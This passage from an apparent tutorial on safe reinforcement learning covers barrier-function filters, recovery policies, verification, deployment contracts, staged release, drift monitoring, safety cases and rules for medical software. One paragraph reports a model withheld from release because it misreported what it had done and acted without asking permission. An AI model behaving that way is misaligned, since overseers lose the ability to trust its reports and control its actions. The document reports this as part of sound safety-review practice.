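With α = 1 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 2 metres per second, and a robot half a metre away may approach at up to 0.5 metres per second. At the wall, the robot must not move any closer. A robot that starts on the safe side and always meets the condition therefore never crosses the boundary.

A safety filter makes the smallest change to the proposed action that satisfies the condition. If the policy proposes moving towards the wall at 3 metres per second from 2 metres away, the filter reduces that speed to 2 metres per second and leaves any sideways movement alone. With only one constraint, the correction has a simple formula, so it takes little computing time.

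The designer must know h and how actions change it, and the robot must be able to carry out the correction. A large α lets the robot approach fast and brake late, which may require harder braking than it can manage, while a small α makes it slow down near every obstacle. Measurements of h must also be accurate. If a sensor overestimates the distance by 10 centimetres, the filter with α = 1 will let the robot touch the wall at 0.1 metres per second. The proof assumes continuous time, so a controller that acts at intervals needs short steps or an extra margin.

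#### Taking the filter away

Some teams would like to use the filter only in training, because a deployed robot's sensors may be too noisy or its computer too slow to run it. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested whether a policy can learn the filter's behaviour. In training, they filtered unsafe actions and penalised the policy whenever the filter intervened. They compared this with using only the filter, only the penalty or neither, in a simple two-dimensional navigation task with 1,000 random layouts.

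| Used in training | Success with the filter on | Success with no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was off, the policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy with no safety training. Training didn't discourage dangerous actions, because the filter always corrected them and the reward didn't change. The policy trained with both the filter and the penalty kept most of its safe behaviour when the filter was off, but its failure rate still rose from 1.0% to 7.3%.

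When tested without the filter, policies trained with both the filter and the penalty scored 0.8 points higher than those trained with the penalty alone, which is within the margin of error for 1,000 layouts. With random disturbances added to the robot's movement, the gap grew to 4.1 points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

Yang and colleagues then trained policies in simulation for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the real robot without a filter. The robot steered around obstacles even when its commands would have led to a collision. It also climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where it had caught its feet and stumbled when running a policy trained without the barrier function. These trials show that the method can work on a complex robot, but the researchers did not report success rates for the humanoid.

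### Recovery policies

A recovery policy is a separate controller that takes over when the system leaves a region the designer considers safe, and keeps control until the system returns. A filter corrects one action at a time, while a recovery, such as getting a stumbling robot upright, may take many steps. The designer needs a way to detect when the system has left the safe region and a controller that can already bring it back. A recovery policy does not guarantee safety in general, because the recovery can fail.

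Recovery also complicates learning. If the program treats the recovery policy's actions as the main policy's, the main policy gets credit or blame for actions it did not choose. SafeExplorer, a modified form of PPO, leaves those actions out of the policy gradient. It also trains the main policy to imitate the recovery policy, but only in recoveries that succeeded. The safe region starts small and grows during training.

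| Simulated robot | Falls in training, PPO | Falls in training, SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls while training the recovery policy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255 times | 21.3 times |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43 times | 2.0 times |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21 times | 2.8 times |

The last column is the fair comparison for a team that has no recovery controller yet. The larger reductions apply if the team already has one or will reuse it for many training runs. SafeExplorer's final return matched or exceeded PPO's on all three robots. But on HalfCheetah, CPO and PPO with a Lagrangian had about as few falls as SafeExplorer without any recovery policy, though their returns were lower.

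The size of the safe region controls how much performance the team gives up. When Daneshmand and colleagues kept the region at a quarter of its full size throughout training, Ant fell only 4 times but reached a return of 990, compared with about 2,700 when the region grew.

A poor recovery policy can be worse than none. On the Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, and adaptations of two earlier recovery methods led to over 50,000 falls, more than PPO with no recovery. On a fourth robot, weak recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO and prevented the main policy from learning the task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring a recovery controller's success rate before using it in training.

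In further runs, they regularly switched off the recovery policy during training to test the main policy on its own. The table gives averages over the last fifth of training.

| Simulated robot | Return with recovery | Return without it | Falls per episode without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,671 | 4,670 | 0.00 |
| Ant | 2,906 | 2,912 | 0.12 |
| Go1 | 5,384 | 4,800 | 0.39 |

Without the recovery policy, Ant earned the same return but fell in 12% of episodes, so the return alone would not have revealed the risk. Go1 still depended on the recovery policy for about 5% of its steps, and without it, Go1's return dropped by 11% and it fell in 39% of episodes. The developers intend the recovery policy to stay on when the robot is in use. As with the navigation filter, a test with the safety layer running reveals little about the policy alone, so a team should also test what happens if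 the layer fails.

### Proving properties of a trained network

Formal verification means trying to prove that a finished policy has a stated property for every state in a given set, including untested states. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) distinguishes proofs about a single decision from proofs about a whole run.

For a single decision, the proof covers a set of inputs X and a set of forbidden outputs Y. Suppose a robot has an obstacle directly ahead. X contains every sensor reading within a given error of the true one, and Y contains every output that makes the robot go forward. The verifier must show that no input in X leads to an output in Y. This needs no model of the environment, but it proves nothing about what happens after the decision, so the robot could still turn left into another obstacle.

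One approach is to search for an input that breaks the property. Any such input gives the team a concrete failure to study, and if a complete search finds none, the property holds. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

A faster approach calculates limits on the output, layer by layer, but the limits may be too loose. Suppose a network makes two copies of an input between 0 and 1 and subtracts one from the other, so the output is always 0. A verifier that tracks only the range of each copy will calculate limits of −1 and 1. If it splits the input into ten smaller ranges and checks each one, the limits shrink to ±0.1. But for a network with ten inputs, splitting each one into ten ranges gives 10 billion cases to check.

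A proof about a whole run must show that the system never reaches an unsafe state from any starting state in the set. This requires a model of how actions change the state, or at least limits on how they can change it. The verifier calculates all the states the system could reach after one step, then all those reachable from there, and so on. Any overestimate carries over to the next step. If each step makes the calculated region 5% too wide, the region is about 130 times its true width after 100 steps, and the verifier can no longer rule out a collision even if none is possible.

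According to *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025), such proofs are practical only for small controllers with hundreds of neurons, and directly verifying planners with millions of neurons is intractable. The paper therefore has a large network propose a path and a small, verified controller follow it. The humanoid's policy in CBF-RL is a fairly small network, but with 896 neurons in its hidden layers, it is still near the limit.

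Other tools can handle larger networks because they estimate the probability of an unsafe action instead of proving safety. If the barrier function is itself a learned network, the team has to verify that network too. Retraining the policy invalidates the proof, just as it invalidates test results.

### Choosing a limit

The choice depends on the harm and on what the team knows in advance. A limit on average cost suits frequent, minor harms such as wear. If a single event would be unacceptable, a shield or barrier function is better, provided that someone can write the rule and build a trustworthy model. A team can also combine methods, such as a cost limit for wear and a shield against collisions.

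| Method | Assumption | Guarantee | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximising CVaR | Training includes enough of the worst episodes | None for a single episode; favours policies with better bad outcomes | The test contains no disaster, or high rewards offset the harm |
| Constrained process with a Lagrangian | The cost counts every relevant harm, and training converges | Average cost within the limit at the end of training | Violations during training, or many violations in a few episodes |
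| Constraint checked against many possible models | Known limit on model error, and a safe starting policy | Average cost within the limit throughout training, with high probability | None of the sampled models is close to the real system |
| Shield with a known model | Correct model and rule, and a safe starting state | The rule always holds, or holds with a chosen probability | The model omits a hazard, or pessimism blocks useful actions |
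| Shield with a learned model | Enough data on every state and action | The chosen probability holds once the estimates are accurate | The target is missed, or the policy achieves almost nothing |
| Control barrier function | Known boundary, accurate measurements and sufficient control | The system stays inside the boundary | Sensor error, late braking, or a policy that relies on the filter |
| Recovery policy | A reliable recovery controller and a suitable safe region | None in general; fewer failures if recovery works | Recovery fails or starts too late |
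| Verification of one decision | A precise property and set of inputs | No forbidden action for any input in the set | The situation is outside the set, or a permitted action leads to danger later |
| Verification of a whole run | The same, plus a model or limits on the system's behaviour | No unsafe state from any starting state in the set | The network is too large, or the calculated limits are too loose |

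## Deciding whether to deploy, and monitoring afterwards

A policy that has passed its tests usually still has known weaknesses, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it anyway. The decision is fairer if the team writes down what it will accept before seeing the results, because a team that has spent a year on a policy can find excuses for its failures.

### A contract fixed in advance

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) calls this document a deployment contract. It states the operating conditions and how common each one is, the highest acceptable failure rate (ε), the highest acceptable chance of approving an unsafe policy (α), and the fallback controller. In the paper's tests, 70% of scenarios were ordinary and 30% were stressful, with conditions such as noisy sensors or delayed controls. The tests set ε at 5% and α at 10%.

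The contract also has to define failure. Jang and colleagues start each run with a score of 1, then subtract half the share of time it spends outside the safety limits and smaller penalties for bad worst cases and slow recovery. A run fails if it scores below 0.8. Spending a fifth of the time outside the limits subtracts only 0.1, so such a run can still count as a success, which may be acceptable for paper moisture but not for boiler pressure.

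### Deploy, reject or abstain

DEPLOY-RL starts with a stress test that searches for the boundary between success and failure, mainly in conditions that the contract treats as common. A neural network then converts the results into a predicted risk p̂ between 0 and 1.

To find out how far the network underestimates risk, Jang and colleagues applied it to 500 other policies whose failure rates they had measured separately. Each policy gets an error score

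s = max(0, y − p̂)

where y is 1 if the policy failed in more than 5% of scenarios and 0 otherwise. Safe policies always score 0. An unsafe policy with a predicted risk of 0.97 scores 0.03, and one that the network thought was safe scores close to 1. The safety margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores, so about 90% of policies score no more than q. The decision rule is

deploy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05
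reject if p̂ > 0.05
otherwise abstain, and leave the fallback in control

If q is 0.02, for example, the rule deploys policies with a predicted risk of up to 0.03 and abstains between 0.03 and 0.05.

Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL on a simulated paper mill and a standard simulation of a chemical plant. Of the policies it deployed, 4.4% failed, compared with 8.6% for the best baseline. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. When the researchers adjusted each method to decide on 85% of policies, the gap narrowed, with failure rates of 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL and 7.2% for the closest competitor. DEPLOY-RL's failure rate rose to 16.4% when it could not abstain.

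On the same measure, a cautious form of model predictive control failed 11.2% of the time, and PID control, a simple feedback method common in industry, failed 22.3%. The proposed fallbacks are controllers of these kinds, so abstaining is not automatically safe, and the fallback needs its own test under the same contract.

### What the guarantee covers

Jang and colleagues proved that the probability that a policy is both deployed and unsafe is at most 10%. An unsafe policy can be deployed only if its p̂ is no more than 0.05 − q. Its score is then at least 0.95 + q, which is above q, and a new policy from the same population scores above q at most 10% of the time.

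This guarantee is about a population of policies. If a team trains 1,000 policies in the same way, the rule may deploy up to about 100 unsafe ones. The guarantee does not limit the share of deployed policies that are unsafe, so it still holds if the rule deploys 200 policies and half of them are unsafe. If fewer than 10% of the population are unsafe to begin with, deploying every policy would satisfy it. The 4.4% is therefore an experimental result, and the proof does not guarantee it.

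The new policy must also come from the same population as the 500. A team that trains 20 policies and submits the one with the best score breaks this condition unless it chose each of the 500 the same way.

Testing the policy itself avoids these problems. If it fails at most 3 times in 153 runs drawn at random from the contract's conditions, the team can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. DEPLOY-RL's search used about as many runs, 152 per policy, plus the runs needed to measure the other 500 policies. The search also shows where the policy fails, but the direct test supports a claim about the policy the team will deploy.

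Both approaches depend on the stated conditions. When Jang and colleagues made the actual conditions differ from the contract by 10%, the share of deployed policies that failed rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. With a 30% difference, it was 19.4%, or 9.2% if they kept recalculating the margin from recent data. These results come from simulation, and they recommend running a policy silently on the real system before it takes control.

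### Releasing a policy in stages

Each stage of a release gives the policy more influence and can reveal problems that the previous one could not.

| Stage | Who decides | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | The existing method | Missing or late inputs, unfamiliar states, disagreements | The results of the policy's own actions |
| Advice | A person who sees the policy's recommendation | How people use the advice | What happens when nobody corrects the policy |
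| Limited autonomy | The policy, in a few places or within narrow limits | Real consequences, including delayed ones | Rare failures and the effects of wide use |
| Full use | The policy | Rare failures and changes in the population | What the old method would have achieved, unless some cases still use it |

In silent running, the policy receives live data and the team records what it would have done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised this option in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, according to National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices*. Silent running takes few resources and is nearly harmless, but it tests the policy only in the states that the existing method leads to. For example, if a good driver is controlling the car, the test won't show what the policy would do at the edge of the track.

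Giving a policy limited autonomy can reveal problems that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways once some employees began to use it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures, added monitoring of whole runs and then restored limited access. A small release is useful only if the team can withdraw it, so the first actions under the policy's control should be reversible.

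### What happens when people get advice

A study by Sivaraman and colleagues shows that the advice stage can be very different from a test of the advice alone. Their system for sepsis treatment finds the 100 most similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and ranks the treatments by the share of patients who died. It was not trained by reinforcement learning, and it considers one four-hour period at a time without planning later treatment.

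Weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients put the system's value 2.97 points above the doctors' (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But the estimate was 1.43 points below the doctors' for patients whose plausible treatments varied widely, and 2.98 points below for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems. Although neither shortfall was statistically significant, the system did significantly worse, relative to the doctors, in both groups than with other patients. Severe illness alone did not have this effect.

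The researchers then gave 228 critical care physicians written descriptions of complex cases. Each physician received no advice on one case and one of three kinds of advice on the rest. Five experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand, without seeing the system's output.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
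| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than if they had always followed it. When the advice was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluid with a different decision about vasopressors. Some wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient. However, they moved towards the exact recommendation about as often when it was poor as when it was good, which suggests some overreliance.

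The improvement from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), so the study does not establish that advice helps. The difference between giving a single recommendation and listing options to avoid was significant. The study used only six cases, and its measure was expert opinion, not survival.

A good result at the advice stage is weak evidence that a system will do well on its own. If a hospital saw the 56.3% and let the system treat such patients by itself, the relevant figure would be 31.8%. Before letting the system act alone, a team should therefore check how often people changed its advice and whether the changes improved it.

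### Noticing that conditions have changed

After release, the team should monitor the policy's inputs, actions and outcomes. Outcomes matter most but can arrive too late. If a group of hospitals treats 20 patients a day and judges success by survival after 90 days, it will have treated 1,800 more patients before it knows how many of the first day's patients survived.

Monitoring the inputs reveals some changes immediately, such as older patients or a new type of sensor. But an input can change without doing harm, and an action's effect can change while the inputs look the same. In the workshop, a tougher material would change how often "good" leads to "worn", but not the states themselves. To detect this, the team would have to compare predicted and actual transitions.

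Frequent checks raise the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate achieves it only if the team runs the test once. If the team runs it ten times as data accumulates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%, and it keeps rising with more checks.

A running likelihood ratio avoids this. Suppose easing should wear the machine out in 10% of weeks, and the manager wants to know if the rate has risen to 40%, at which always easing loses money. The ratio starts at 1. After each week of easing, the manager multiplies it by the probability of the result at a rate of 40%, divided by its probability at 10%:

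worn out: 0.4/0.1 = 4
still good: 0.6/0.9 = 2/3

If the rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the expected ratio stays at 1. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The manager can therefore check every week and sound the alarm at 20, and this limit on false alarms holds however long the checks continue. If the true rate is 50%, the alarm sounds after about seven weeks of easing on average.

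The ratio becomes tiny after a long good period, so a later change would take a long time to raise it. The usual remedy is to reset it to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms will then happen eventually, but with an alarm level of 1,000 they are at least 1,000 weeks apart on average. A rise to 50% takes about 14 weeks to detect.

### When a policy changes the people it serves

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests going for a walk, as its main example of a learning system that people can abandon. Too many suggestions become a burden, and users stop responding or leave.

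A bad policy can look good when its results come only from the users who stay. Suppose 500 keen users walk 8,000 steps a day and 500 reluctant ones walk 4,000, for an average of 6,000. A new policy has no effect on how much anyone walks, but it annoys 300 reluctant users into deleting the app. The average among the remaining 700 is about 6,860, so the policy appears to have increased walking by 14%. If the policy also learns from the remaining users, its next version will suit keen walkers even better.

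To detect this, the team can count everyone who started and keep a randomly chosen group on the old method. It can also keep some randomness in the policy. The second and third deployments of HeartSteps kept the probability of sending a suggestion from getting too close to 0 or 1. This probably reduced the immediate benefit, but the program continued to record what happened both with and without a suggestion, which later off-policy estimates need.

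### Retraining and old evidence

Earlier tests do not cover a retrained policy, so the team can either repeat them for each version or test the whole learning procedure and then leave it unchanged.

HeartSteps took the second approach within each deployment. Gazi and colleagues explain that in a clinical trial, the team often has to specify the learning algorithm and its settings in advance, because changing them partway can invalidate the results. The policy still changes as data arrive, so the trial tests the algorithm rather than any single policy. If the algorithm also pools data across participants, one participant's response affects another's treatment, so the participants are no longer independent and standard methods can understate the margin of error.

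The researchers made larger changes between deployments. In the first, the app sent suggestions at random to inactive adults, with a 60% chance each time. The second, for people with mildly high blood pressure, had too little data on each person to learn the long-term effects of a suggestion. The researchers therefore estimated these effects from the first deployment and added them to the immediate reward, which was based on steps in the next 30 minutes. This made learning feasible but assumed that the two groups respond similarly. In later versions, the researchers removed ineffective suggestions, changed the reward and added sensors, each time after analysing the earlier data.

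A guarantee about a population of policies, like DEPLOY-RL's, is more useful for a system that retrains regularly than for a single policy. But the guarantee no longer holds if the new versions learn from a different kind of data than the policies used for calibration did, which is likely to happen as the world changes.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence and assumptions for each. For a delivery robot, the claim "it will not hit pedestrians" might depend on a shield whose braking model assumes dry roads. A reviewer can then ask what happens in the rain. A list of test scores is harder to question because it does not show which claim each score supports.

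OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases as part of a staged process. Models start in research, inside isolated computer systems, then go to employees, and finally to the public. Each advance requires a safety review of whether the combined protections are sufficient for what the model can do and the access it will have. In the research stage, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain how the model will behave. Later, when the model has more access, the safety case depends more on the model's own behaviour.

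These reviews can stop a release, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI did so because the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may examine such decisions, but the company is still judging its own product. An outside reviewer would have less reason to accept a weak argument.

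### Rules for medical software that changes

In medicine, the regulator is that outside reviewer, and updates are particularly difficult because each one could require a new application. A 2022 US law lets manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. According to FDA slides on the law, changes consistent with an approved plan need no supplemental application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies this approach to devices that use AI.

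In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. Such a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how they will be tested and released, and assess their risks, both individually and combined. The manufacturer sets numerical acceptance criteria beforehand and must have a way to ensure that a change that misses them is not released. The principles are not binding, and some countries may not accept such plans.

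Suppose a company retrains its insulin controller every year. Its plan could state which new data it will use, how it will test each version, and how much time patients may spend with dangerously low glucose. The company would not use a version that exceeds this limit. The plan cannot cover treating a condition outside the controller's approved purpose. Changes to the plan itself, such as relaxing the glucose limit, will usually need approval too.

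Some software that advises doctors is exempt from medical device rules. Mondaq's *"Deregulation" On The Menu* (2026) reports that software giving a specific treatment directive normally does not qualify for the exemption. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has said it will not enforce the rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This policy would not easily cover recommendations for the complex sepsis cases, because the experts thought at least three treatments in each were likely to help.

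The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests matching the level of scrutiny to a device's clinical importance and autonomy. The paper is not guidance and creates no requirements (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

### A full decision for the machine controller

Suppose the workshop's owner is considering a learned controller that reads the machine's temperature and vibration each week and decides whether to push or ease. In simulation it earns 5.2 a week, compared with about 4.5 for always easing. But pushing a hot machine can cause an emergency stop, which breaks parts and costs 500. The owner sets a limit of one stop in 1,000 weeks, because stops at that rate would cost 0.5 a week on average, most of the expected gain of about 0.7.

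| Term | Contract |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Current materials, both sensors working |
| Failure | An emergency stop (ordinary wear does not count) |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 in 1,000 weeks |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Simulator test | 10,000 weeks, each from a separate run, with at most 4 failures |
| Fallback | Always ease |

The team chose a test of 10,000 weeks because a controller that fails on average once every 5,000 weeks then has a 95% chance of passing. The controller failed twice, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 6.3 per 10,000 weeks, or about 1 in 1,600, so it passes.

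The team then checks the simulator against the workshop's history. In 520 weeks of easing, the real machine had one emergency stop. The simulated rate for easing is 1 in 2,000 weeks, but the real rate could be as high as 4.74/520, or about 1 in 110. The simulator could therefore underestimate the rate by a factor of 18, and the controller meets the limit only if that factor is below 1.6. The team cannot confirm from this history that easing meets the limit either, but easing remains the fallback because the owner already accepts its risks.

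Past records cannot show what happens when the machine is pushed, because the manager never pushed it. During 26 weeks of silent running, the vibration sensor fails twice and sends a zero. The controller processes the zero as no vibration and recommends pushing. The team adds a rule that the machine is eased whenever a reading is missing.

The verdict is to abstain, because the estimated failure rate of 1 in 5,000 is too low to justify rejecting the controller, but the uncertainty about the simulator is too large to justify deploying it. Collecting enough evidence on one machine would take about 3,000 weeks (58 years) without a stop.

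The manufacturer, however, can run a trial in 100 workshops with the same machine and materials, where operators watch for overheating. It plans to run the trial for 48 weeks, or 4,800 machine-weeks in total, and will accept at most one stop, including any that an operator prevents. It counts one, so the upper limit on the weekly stop rate is 4.74/4,800, just under 1 in 1,000, and the owner deploys the controller under the contract. This limit assumes that stops in different workshops are independent, which would be false if a shared software update introduced a fault.

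The owner also decides in advance what will end the controller's use:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A sensor reading is missing | Ease until the sensor works |
| The workshop takes on a new material | Ease, and test the controller with that material |
| An emergency stop | Ease until the team has found the cause |
| The likelihood ratio for wear reaches 1,000 | Suspend the controller and measure the wear rates again |
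| The manufacturer retrains the controller | Keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests |

It is reasonable for one workshop to suspend its controller after a single stop. A controller at the limit has about a 5% chance of a stop in a year, so a good controller will rarely be suspended. The manufacturer needs a different rule, because 100 machines at the limit would have about five stops a year in total.

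A fallback must also work from whatever state the policy leaves the system in. Easing has a good record on machines that have always been eased, but it may do worse on one that the controller has been pushing for months. The team should test this in the simulator and practise switching to the fallback on the real machine before they need it.

Easing is also not the right response to every alarm. When a material is as tough as the one described earlier, always easing loses money, so the owner should stop taking work with that material until the team has calculated a new policy.
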